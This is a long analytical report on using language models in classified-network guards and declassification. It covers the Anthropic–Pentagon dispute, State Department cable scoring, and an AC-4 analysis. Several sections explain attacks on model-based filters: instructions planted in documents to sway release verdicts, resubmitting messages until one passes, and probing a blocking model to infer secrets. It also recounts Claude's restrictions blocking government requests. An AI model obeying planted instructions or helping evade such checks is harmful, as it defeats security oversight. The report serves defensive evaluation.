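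A model may also combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. In February 2024 Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led a Pentagon task force on generative AI, gave the example of working out from scattered details where and when a unit will be. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, he could not officially say whether this was a problem yet, but his team was writing a classification guide for language models. He also doubted whether people could trust a model's answer to be real, which makes its classification harder to judge.

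Another risk comes from connecting a model to a store of documents. A search program finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026), Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, warns that a search could retrieve a document the user is not cleared to read if it does not strictly enforce classification. He recommends keeping the model and the prompts inside the protected network and filtering the search by each document's attributes. The filter applies an ordinary access rule before documents reach the model, so security does not depend on the model withholding information from its user.

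### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

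That period ended in early September, apparently before the work was finished. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the workloads had moved to other suppliers' models and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

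Two federal courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government first argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after deployment, then backed away from this claim. The court found that Anthropic had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose internal workings people cannot readily inspect.

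On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes the law, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, to spy on, deny or disrupt its use.

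The majority pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. The majority did not rely on the existence of a back door.

The evidence of past refusals looks fairly thin. In one incident the government cited in the California case, some prompts failed at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The California court found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious or even negligent.

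At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges had suggested that the exclusion was justified because AI is unpredictable and the government distrusted the supplier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objected to the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that it widens the legal meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

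### What the ruling means for a guard

The appeals court was reviewing a purchasing decision and did not set a technical standard for guards. But its concern about a supplier's influence would matter more for a model that helps decide what leaves a classified network than for one that summarises reports.

The maker of an ordinary guard can also put something harmful in its product, which is one reason testers examine the source code. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can find an unwanted rule by reading them. Cutting the supplier off after delivery, as with Claude Gov, prevents later changes but does not remove a tendency that the supplier trained into the model beforehand.

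Restrictions like those in the Anthropic case would mostly cause false blocks. For example, a model trained not to help with nuclear weapons might refuse to give a verdict on a message about a convoy carrying nuclear material. A well-designed guard would treat the refusal as an error and hold the message, so no secret would get out, but the message might arrive too late. A hidden tendency to approve certain messages would be far more dangerous. The California court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

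The government's concession in California also suggests that changing suppliers does not solve the problem. The replacement models are black boxes too, and their makers shape their behaviour through training. A company's acceptance of "all lawful uses" settles the contract dispute but does not show how its model will behave.

Changing the model in a guard would probably also take longer than changing it in an analyst's software. The department needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and a guard with a new model would presumably have to go back to the laboratory as well.

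### The State Department's cables

Judging by public accounts, the State Department has gone further than any other agency in letting software sort documents for release. American rules require agencies to review classified records for declassification after 25 years, and the amount of digital material is growing quickly. According to figures cited in *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024), Bill Clinton's presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital information and Barack Obama's holds 250.

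The department trained its own models on past decisions by human reviewers. It used them on its cables from 1998, which reached the 25-year mark in 2023, and by August 2024 the models had reviewed more than 450,000 cables in total. Klein says the department now largely automates this work.

In a June 2024 briefing, ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, showed how the model sorts cables. The model gives each cable a score between 0 and 1. It marks cables scoring 0.9 or above as exempt from declassification and those scoring 0.1 or below for release. Cables in between go to further review, presumably by a person. So the model seems to make at least the first decision on the clearest cases, though officials may well check some of them.

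Klein calls the results impressive, citing only the speed and the number of cables. These figures show that the model saves work, but he gives no rate of agreement between the model and human reviewers, so they don't show whether it is accurate. Even a high rate of agreement would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on reviewers' decisions will also have learned some of their mistakes.

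The choice of thresholds depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *s* be the chance that a document has to stay secret, *L* the harm of releasing it wrongly, and *R* the cost of a review. If the reviewer always gets the answer right, releasing the document without a review makes sense only when

sL < R, or s < R / L.

The State Department's scores are probably not exact probabilities, and probably few cables that score just below 0.1 turn out to be sensitive. If the scores were exact, a threshold of 0.1 would mean that officials consider a wrongful release only ten times as bad as a review, which at three minutes a review is equivalent to losing half an hour of a reviewer's time. Officials surely consider a wrongful release worse than that.

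The same threshold of 0.1 would be much too loose for a guard. In the illustrative flow of 10,000 messages a day, 0.5% should not be released. A message with a 9% chance of containing a secret is 18 times as likely to contain one as the average message, but the guard would still release it.

Other differences also make old cables an easier case:

| | Cable from 1998 | Message sent today |
|---|---|---|
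| Age of the information | About 25 years | Often minutes or days |
| Time for the decision | Weeks or months if necessary | Often seconds or minutes |
| Usual result if nobody finds a problem | Release | Release only if every check approves |
| Examples to learn from | Many decisions on similar cables | Few or none for a new operation |
| The author | Was not trying to get past a classifier | Might be |

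Klein points out that mistakes in declassifying old records can endanger human sources, who may still be alive 25 years later. But most military plans lose their value long before then, so a false-release rate that is tolerable for old cables could be disastrous for current messages.

### Declassification tests at the Pentagon and intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have published less about their own work. In 2023 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said they were experimenting with AI tools "to automatically identify records for declassification". Klein found that few people expected software to replace human reviewers altogether.

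In its work for the Defense Department, ARLIS told officials that declassification must remain centred on people and that technology would never replace them. It also criticised giving a document to a language model and simply accepting the answer, because reviewers could not see the reasons for the answer, and if the model was wrong, the agency would have to replace the whole model.

ARLIS proposed using a separate small model or search for each exemption in the declassification guides, which list the kinds of information that must stay secret. In one demonstration on unclassified data, a rule searched for mentions of Agent Orange or napalm in documents about the Vietnam War, and another searched for references to neutral countries. The reviewer could move the cursor over a highlighted passage to see which exemption it matched. Engineers could correct one rule without changing the others.

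Software can apply some exemptions automatically, such as those that depend on a single word. ARLIS said others would always need human review because they depend on context. For these, its tools collect the relevant passages and the reviewer decides. ARLIS also proposed using the tools on the State Department's uncertain cables, to suggest which exemption might apply and why. A language model could be one component of this design, with a limited task.

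Klein also suggests using language models to test a proposed release before publication. When an agency publishes a document with black boxes over the secret words, a model can use the surrounding text and the length of each box to guess what is underneath. It can also compare the document with thousands of earlier releases. Klein expects foreign intelligence agencies to do this, and wants American agencies to try the same attack first. If their model can guess the hidden words, reviewers know they need to remove more. A failed guess is weaker evidence that the release is safe, because an adversary may have stolen documents to train on, or may have a better model next year.

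### Foreign disclosure

Before a guard can pass classified information to an ally, someone has to decide that the ally may have it. In the United States, foreign disclosure officers and several committees make these decisions. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026) examines the process, with a focus on arms sales, and does not mention any AI tool.

About 7,000 arms sales cases go through this review each year. A disclosure officer first looks for an existing policy or precedent that covers the request. If there is one, the request goes to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency for final approval. Otherwise, the military department has to adopt a policy, refuse the request or send it to specialist reviewers, such as those for stealth technology or encryption. A refusal by any relevant reviewer stops the sale, at least in its original form.

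One official estimated that more than 70% of cases gain approval because they continue earlier sales. That would leave about 2,000 cases a year that need more thought. These figures are the department's estimates, and GAO did not independently check them.

Language models seem well suited to searching for precedents. Disclosure officers are scarce, and some move to another post just as they become proficient. The Navy alone estimated that it was short 126 full-time staff. Each military department keeps its own database, so an Army officer reviewing a weapon with Navy parts may have to ask a Navy colleague which rules apply.

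The Defense Department is considering a common system for recording policy decisions. Some officials worry that storing policies of different classifications together would be a security risk. A language model that searched them would raise the same concern, because it could give an officer an answer based on a policy that the officer is not cleared to read. The search would need the kind of access filter that Wilcom recommends.

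Faster searching would help most with routine cases. State Department officials told GAO that the reviews are deliberately slow and that speeding them up could be dangerous. During the war in Ukraine, the Pentagon completed some reviews within hours by using overtime and putting off other work. In all these cases officials made the decision. A guard then only has to apply it, for example by letting through messages whose labels permit release to the receiving ally.

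### Is there a guard with a language model inside?

A product can connect AI to a classified network without using AI to decide what leaves it. For example, a guard might carry satellite images up to a network where a model analyses them, or carry the model's report back down, with the guard's ordinary filters still determining what passes. The Amazon service that DISA approved in 2025 shows that cloud companies supply cross-domain transfers as well as AI, but it doesn't show that a model controls the transfers.

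The War Department's agreements, ARLIS's tests and GAO's report do not describe a guard in which a language model decides what to release. Infodas has proposed something closer, which is to check content with AI before it reaches a guard. The lack of public documentation is only weak evidence that no such guard is in use, since guard makers sell mainly to governments and can keep their filters' details private. The Air Force has made automated multilevel security a priority in its AI strategy, so such guards could still be introduced.

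Language models may influence releases sooner through security classification guides. In an undated small-business research notice, the Department of War asks for software that uses the models to help staff write and manage these guides on networks up to Top Secret. The department says the manual process leads to errors, inconsistency and overclassification.

An official would presumably still have to approve each guide. But if the official missed a model's mistake in a 60-page draft, the label, the word list and the human review could all fail, as they can when a guide is outdated. Even a guard that contains no AI could then release the secret.

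### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The model was Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

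An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

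The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claims an outsider broke in. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist, whose report had spread the quotation, said that he had quoted Warner accurately but that social media users had left out the context. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* adds that the testers had paired Mythos with other tools under specific simulated conditions. The claim that the model "broke into" the systems rests on a senator's account of a private conversation, and the milder version rests on one anonymous official.

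These public accounts do not mention a guard or establish whether the testers started Mythos on a classified or an unclassified network. If they started it inside a classified network, it did not have to cross a boundary, and the result is not evidence about guards. If they started it on an unclassified network, it would have had to get through or around a guard, which would be much more alarming.

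Even the milder version matters for guards, because they contain a lot of complicated software for reading files. In earlier tests, Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Similar flaws could well exist in a guard's older filters. The NSA could use such a model to find them first, but its access is not assured. In June 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency had lost access to the newer version.

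## A language model in the release path, judged by the rules for guards

No official ruling on language models in release decisions is public. But NIST wrote its AC-4 control for filters of every kind, so this analysis uses the control's enhancements as a test. The NSA's restricted requirements may be stricter or may already address models.

How much harm a model's mistake can do depends mainly on what its answer can change. Suppose the logistics officer on SIPRNet writes a few paragraphs of free text to the port authority. A language model could do any of five jobs in sending that text. The numbers in brackets refer to AC-4 enhancements.

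| Job | What a model error can cause | Rules it fits | Rules it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a human reviewer | A false release if the reviewer relies on it, or wasted time | Human review (9) | Logging (26) |
| Can block but not approve | A false block | Search for unsanctioned information (15) | Error-free completion (29), logging (26) |
| Can approve | A false release | Automation where possible (9) | Independent filters (27), logging (26) |
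| Rewrites the text before ordinary filters check it | Wrong facts, or a secret in new words | Modification (23), normalised format (24) | Fully enumerated formats (14), if the result is still free text |
| Helps write or prove the guard's software | A fault in the guard, if tests and proofs miss it | Simple transfer programs (32) | Independent filters (27), if one model writes both |

### Advising the reviewer

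In the first arrangement, the model marks passages that may be sensitive and points to the matching entry in the classification guide, and a person decides whether to release the material. This arrangement fits the rules most easily, because NIST allows human review where full automation is not possible and does not restrict the aids a reviewer may use.

The risk is that reviewers read less carefully when the model has marked nothing. The earlier example assumed that reviewers wrongly approve one in five of the flagged messages that should not go. Suppose that, with a model's help, they wrongly approve only 5% of those in which it marks the secret, but 40% of those in which it doesn't. If the model marks a share *c* of the secrets, the reviewers' error rate is

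0.05c + 0.4(1 − c).

The rate falls from 20% to 8.5% when *c* is 90%, but rises to 22.5% when *c* is 50%. The reviewers would do better without the model if *c* were below about 57%.

The percentages are invented, but a model could fall below that point. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study of language models that moderated real online content. The models rarely flagged harmless posts, but they caught as few as 43.1% of complex violations. Current models would probably do better, and moderation is a different task, so the figure is mainly a reason to measure *c* before giving reviewers the tool. An organisation can also have reviewers record a verdict before they see the model's marks. This takes longer, but it keeps the two judgements separate and shows how often each is wrong.

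### Blocking without the power to approve

A model that can only block messages adds one more condition for release. The label check, the word search and any human review all stay in place. If the model misses a secret, the guard is no less secure than it was without the model, but the model can cause false blocks by rejecting harmless messages.

An organisation can check whether a model has only the power to block by considering what would happen if the model were unplugged. If messages it now holds would go out, the model was blocking them. If messages that now go out would have to wait for a reviewer, the model was approving them, whatever the design documents call it. An organisation that installs a blocking model and then dismisses half its reviewers has given the model some power to approve.

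False blocks can still take up a lot of reviewers' time. In the illustrative flow of 10,000 messages a day, the word list passes five messages that should not be released and about 9,450 harmless ones. Suppose a model reads everything the list has passed, catches three of the five and flags 1% of the harmless messages. Reviewers then get about 98 more messages, or nearly five hours of work a day, and false releases fall by up to three a day. Many organisations would accept that. If the model flags 5% of the harmless messages, reviewers get about 24 extra hours of work a day.

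Kumar and colleagues compared commercial moderation services, smaller classifiers and language models acting as judges, using both attacks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They found that stricter filtering often made a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, whose filter was in the comparison, and the models they tested are now old. None of the tests involved classified information. The study is therefore better evidence that the trade-off exists than of what a guard's error rates would be.

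They also report that language-model judges typically take five to ten times as long as classifiers. The extra time hardly matters for a message about a supply ship but could matter a lot for targeting data.

They also tested length limits, because many filters could read only a limited amount of text, for example 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,000 words. If a model silently ignores the rest of a long report, a secret on the last page goes unchecked. Under enhancement 29, a guard should treat an overlong document as an error, and do the same when the model refuses to answer, takes too long, or returns anything other than one of two permitted verdicts.

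### Approving

Suppose the model's approval lets a message skip the human reviewer. Messages need a reviewer mostly when labels and word lists are not enough to decide whether to release them, so the remaining filters are unlikely to catch a secret the model misses.

AC-4 partly supports both sides. NIST expects organisations to use filters wherever an automated decision is possible, and a supporter could argue that language models have made it possible for free text. Enhancement 8, however, describes unstructured data as data whose form does not help anyone develop rules about its classification. A model can produce a verdict without such rules, but that does not make the verdict reliable. The wording of AC-4 cannot settle the dispute because it sets no maximum error rate.

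### Rewriting for ordinary filters

A model can also turn the officer's paragraphs into something that ordinary filters can check. For example, it could fill in a form by choosing one of 50 ports, one of the next 90 days and one of eight ship sizes. The form allows only 36,000 messages (50 × 90 × 8), compared with about 10^286 for a remarks field of 200 characters. The ruleset's author can decide in advance which ports, dates and sizes the filter may release.

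This use fits the rules well. Enhancement 23 provides for changing information that must not be released, and enhancement 14 calls for formats that restrict structure and content. The model can run outside the guard, like the high-side programs that prepare messages for M-Guard.

The main danger is then that the model gets a fact wrong. If it writes 14 March instead of 15 March, the date passes the format check and the tugs come on the wrong day. The officer should therefore read the completed form and sign that version, not the original.

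Rewriting is much riskier if the result is still free text. A model might replace "LARK" with "the northern submarine patrol", which removes the codeword but leaves the secret. The message would then pass a word search that would have stopped the original. A guard can search both versions and send both to a reviewer if the original contains a dirty word, but this does not help if the original contains none.

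### Instructions inside the document

Instruction injection occurs when a language model follows text inside a document as a command instead of treating it as data. An ordinary word search is not vulnerable to this, because it only compares the text with a list. A language model receives its instructions and the document as a single sequence of tokens. If the document contains an instruction to classify it as harmless, the model may do so.

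An honest analyst might copy a passage from a foreign website into a report without noticing that it contains an instruction to the model. An outsider could then influence a release decision without an account on the classified network. Rebuilding the file first removes some hidden text but leaves any instruction in the visible text.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, argues that telling a model to ignore such commands cannot give a guarantee. The component that enforces a security rule should be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify completely, and an instruction to a model is none of these. His design therefore has two parts:

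- Ordinary code gives each source of text a fixed level of trust. It decides from the trusted sources alone which task the model performs and whether any outside action follows.
- The model first rewrites less trusted text as plain statements without commands. The software then puts each source between markers that contain a random code, so that a document cannot imitate a more trusted source.

Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text cannot change the task or authorise an action. He could only measure how well the second part keeps such text from influencing the model's answer. On test cases he had not used for tuning, the defence raised the share of attacks that an unmodified Gemma 4 26B model withstood from 27% to 94%, but lowered the quality of its ordinary answers by about 4%. When the attacks adapted to the defence, the model withstood 87%.

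This is a large improvement, but at 87% about one attack in eight still succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87^10). The results come from one researcher and one fairly small model, and the task was not to judge classified documents.

The proof also gives less protection to a guard than to an assistant that summarises web pages. If the assistant's answer is corrupted, the result is a bad summary, and the proved code prevents anything worse. In a guard where a model approves messages, the model's answer itself authorises the release. Shkolnikov's rules would not allow this, because they give anything derived from several sources the trust level of the least trusted one, so a verdict based on an untrusted document is untrusted and cannot authorise a release. A model that can only block messages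 fits the purpose of these rules much better, since a message still needs every approval it would need without the model.

Cleaning the text before the model judges it is also risky, because the rewriting meant to drop commands and irrelevant material could also drop a secret. If the guard then releases the original file, nobody has checked the dropped part. To avoid this, the guard would have to release the cleaned version, which makes the model a rewriter, or have something else check the original.

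### When the same document gets different verdicts

AC-4 does not expressly require a filter to give the same file the same verdict every time, perhaps because ordinary filters normally do. A language model whose output is partly random may give different verdicts on the same file.

This matters most if senders can resubmit a message. Suppose a model that can approve releases holds a certain secret message 98% of the time. A sender who submits it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.98^50). The guard can store and reuse the verdict for each file, but changing one comma makes a new file, so the guard should also limit and log repeated attempts.

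Switching off the model's randomness helps make its decisions repeatable, but may not be enough. A busy processor can add the same numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences occasionally change a close decision. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the hardware, the software and the order of calculation the same, though this usually makes the model slower.

Another approach is to run the model five times and hold the message if any run flags it. This catches secrets that the model usually recognises but sometimes misses. It does little for secrets that the model consistently misses because, as Shkolnikov points out, a model checking its own work tends to overlook the same errors again. Perfect repeatability makes verdicts easier to test and investigate, but the model will still get the same messages wrong every time.

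### Do two models count as two filters?

NIST defines independent filters by their code, libraries and processes, which leaves out the main problem with language models. Two companies could run copies of the same model on completely different software. Their filters would arguably meet the definition but give nearly the same verdicts, because the verdicts depend on the model's learned weights and not on the software that runs it.

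Two different models are better, but they may have been trained on much of the same public text by similar methods. If neither was trained on many examples of how an order for winter clothing can reveal a patrol, both will probably miss the disclosure.

Suppose that each model misses 10% of the messages that should not go, and let *r* be the share of the first model's misses that the second one also misses. The share that gets past both is

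0.1 × r.

If the two models fail independently, *r* is 10% and both miss 1% of forbidden messages. If they fail on exactly the same messages, *r* is 100% and both miss 10%, so the second model adds nothing. With 50 forbidden messages a day, they would release one every two days in the first case, five a day in the second, and two a day if *r* were 40%.

Testers can estimate *r* by giving both models the same messages and counting how many both miss. That would be a better test of independence than checking that the models come from different suppliers. A word list and a model may well complement each other better than two models do, because the list catches every exact codeword and the model can recognise a paraphrase.

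### How many tests would be enough?

The earlier calculation for a guard that stops all 1,000 test messages works for any number. If a model stops all of *n* randomly chosen messages that should not be released, the highest miss rate *p* that remains plausible with 95% confidence is

p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the model misses fewer than one forbidden message in 100,000, the laboratory therefore needs about 300,000 tests without a miss. If the model misses one, the laboratory needs about 474,000 tests.

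It would be very hard to find that many realistic messages. At 50 forbidden messages a day, the illustrative flow would take more than 16 years to produce them. The public DISC dataset has 2,450 documents. Even if all of them had been classified and a model had caught every one, this would show only that the model's miss rate was below about one in 800. A laboratory could have another language model write the test messages, but these might leave out the kinds of secret that models tend to overlook.

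The calculation also covers only accidents. An attacker looks for a message that the model wrongly approves, rather than sending messages at random. Even 300,000 tests without an error would not measure how hard such a message is to find.

A format check does not need statistical evidence. If a speed field allows 41 values, an engineer can examine all of them. For a small program, a proof can cover every possible input. Evaluating a language model requires statistics because nobody can list its possible inputs or derive its verdicts from a short set of rules.

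### Updates and logs

A delta assessment covers whatever has changed in a guard since its last test. A new version of a language model may change all its learned parameters, which leaves no unchanged part for testers to skip. A model update would therefore probably require a delta assessment almost as large as a full test of the model, though no public rule confirms this.

One new sentence in the model's written instructions could affect the verdict on any message, even though adding it looks more like a change to a ruleset. A new entry in a dirty-word list affects only messages that contain the word. Shkolnikov found a short set of prompts by automated search and says a new model needs its own set. He presents this as an advantage because nobody has to retrain the model, but in a guard, both the model and the prompts would need retesting.

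An owner would therefore have to keep one version for years and could not use a commercial service that the supplier updates on its own schedule. This conflicts with the need for regular updates, which Adam emphasises. One compromise is to freeze the model and give it the current classification guide with each document. The guide can then change without retraining the model, but the owner should at least rerun a standard set of test messages after each revision.

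If the model ran as a separate module, as the Canadian researchers proposed, the guard's own software would need less retesting, but the module would still need its own tests.

The log that enhancement 26 requires is also harder to keep. For a word search, the matching word is enough to explain why a message failed. For a language model, an investigator would need at least:

- the exact document, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it and a stored copy
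- the version of the model and of the software and hardware that ran it
- the full instructions, including any passages from a classification guide
- the randomness settings and the starting number for the random choices
- the complete answer and the verdict that the guard took from it

The investigator can use these to try to reproduce the verdict but still may not learn the reason for it. The model can write an explanation, but this is also generated text and may not describe what decided the result. A better method is to remove one sentence at a time from the message and run the model again. If the verdict changes only when the sentence about the berth is missing, that sentence probably mattered. The log will contain the secrets in every blocked message, so it needs at least as much protection as the high side's other files.

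### Secrets in ordinary sentences

The most difficult messages pass every format check and still reveal a protected fact. "Please have 130 cold-weather coats at the north berth by 3 March" is of ordinary length, uses only permitted characters and contains no dirty words. Whether it is secret depends on whether the coats are for a submarine crew on a secret patrol.

A language model has an advantage here because it can connect coats, a berth and a date. But it can do so reliably only if it has information about the patrol, either from training or from documents the guard supplies. To judge all the traffic from a network, it might need information from more compartments than any single reviewer is allowed to see. To catch facts spread over several messages, it would also need a record of earlier ones.

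When a model has this much information, the form of its output affects how much it can leak. A rewriter with information about the patrol might include it in the new text. A blocking model returns only "hold" or "no objection", so each verdict reveals at most one bit. A sender could still learn about an unfamiliar operation by submitting messages with different dates and seeing which ones the model holds. The guard should therefore not tell the sender why it held a message.

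### Human reviewers make mistakes too

The best argument for including a language model is that existing methods judge meaning poorly. Word lists miss paraphrases, and human reviewers are inconsistent. Brown and Charlebois describe classification as partly subjective and dependent on the assessor's knowledge and training. They found that Canadian policy required accurate markings but gave little concrete guidance on choosing them. AC-4 still permits human review without setting an error rate, and new reviewers don't have to judge 300,000 test messages. It seems unfair to require that test of a model that might make fewer mistakes.

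One reply is that the rules may be too lenient towards human reviewers. Organisations could mix known test messages into the queue and measure how many the reviewers stop. Comparing people and models on the same messages would be much more informative than comparing a model with perfection.

Another reply is that a model's mistakes spread further than a person's. A tired reviewer's mistakes affect one queue for one shift, and a colleague may notice them, while a model's blind spot affects every guard that uses it, at all hours. A reviewer who doubts a message can also call the officer and ask what the coats are for.

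Even a model that is clearly more accurate than the reviewers may prevent more false releases as an additional check than as a replacement. Suppose that the word list flags 45 forbidden messages each day, of which reviewers wrongly approve 20% and a model would wrongly approve 10%. Replacing the reviewers with the model would cut false releases from 9 a day to 4.5. Requiring both to approve would cut them to 1.8, if the reviewers wrongly approve 40% of the messages that the model wrongly approves.

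Keeping both takes about 27 hours of review a day, so the decision depends on how much harm a false release would do and whether the organisation can find the reviewers. The argument from human error is strongest for flows where no person currently reads the free text. A blocking model would add a check on meaning to those flows without removing an existing check.

### AI-written proofs for filter software

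A language model can also help build a guard without taking part in its decisions. The finished guard contains only ordinary code, so no document can give the model instructions and no model update can change a verdict. If the model makes a mistake while writing the code, engineers and laboratory testers may find it before anyone uses the guard.

Writing proofs is the most interesting use of a language model here, because it removes much of the work that held back verified guards like the Texas group's in the 1980s. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. The proofs total 180 million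 lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

The researchers started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on one input after another and look for crashes. A proof covers every input within its limits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned 239 such tests into exact statements that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker confirmed them. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

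Nobody has to read the 180 million lines or trust the model that wrote them, because a faulty proof fails the check. A language model is therefore much easier to accept for writing proofs than for making release decisions, where no program can check whether its verdict was right.

Such a proof could show that no picture below the size limit can crash a guard's decoder the way the photograph with the damaged compression table did. But the proofs cover only the tested entry points of single-threaded programs, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A guard with a different processor or a multithreaded decoder would need new proofs. The libraries may also have other kinds of bugs.

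Two other projects from 2026 worked on software similar to what guards need. Guards have to decompress many files before searching them. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove parts of a decompression library safe, provided that certain conditions hold when other code calls them. The agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions, but people kept control of the specifications. The work also found a case, involving empty input, where the C language does not define what the program should do.

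*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes a proof that covers a small teaching operating system down to the bytes of its compiled kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 for each line of code. The agents and researchers found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the mathematical model of the processor. The bug in the model matters because a proof based on a wrong model can be valid and still not apply to the real machine.

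Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, make the same point about specifications in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). They write that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that choosing these becomes the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. For a guard, engineers can specify that every file passes through every filter, that a crash never leads to a release, and that the output contains only permitted fields, but they still cannot specify which sentences are secret.

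If one model writes both of a guard's JPEG filters, both may contain the same misreading of the format. Proving each filter correct against a specification that contains the same misreading would not reveal the error, so different people should write, or at least check, the two specifications.

Sending a guard's source code to an outside AI service could conflict with the NSA's isolation requirements for developers' networks. Running the model inside the isolated network would avoid this conflict. The laboratory would still test the finished guard, since no public rule lets a proof replace an assessment. But the manufacturer could rerun the proof checker after every change and find some faults before the guard goes back for testing.
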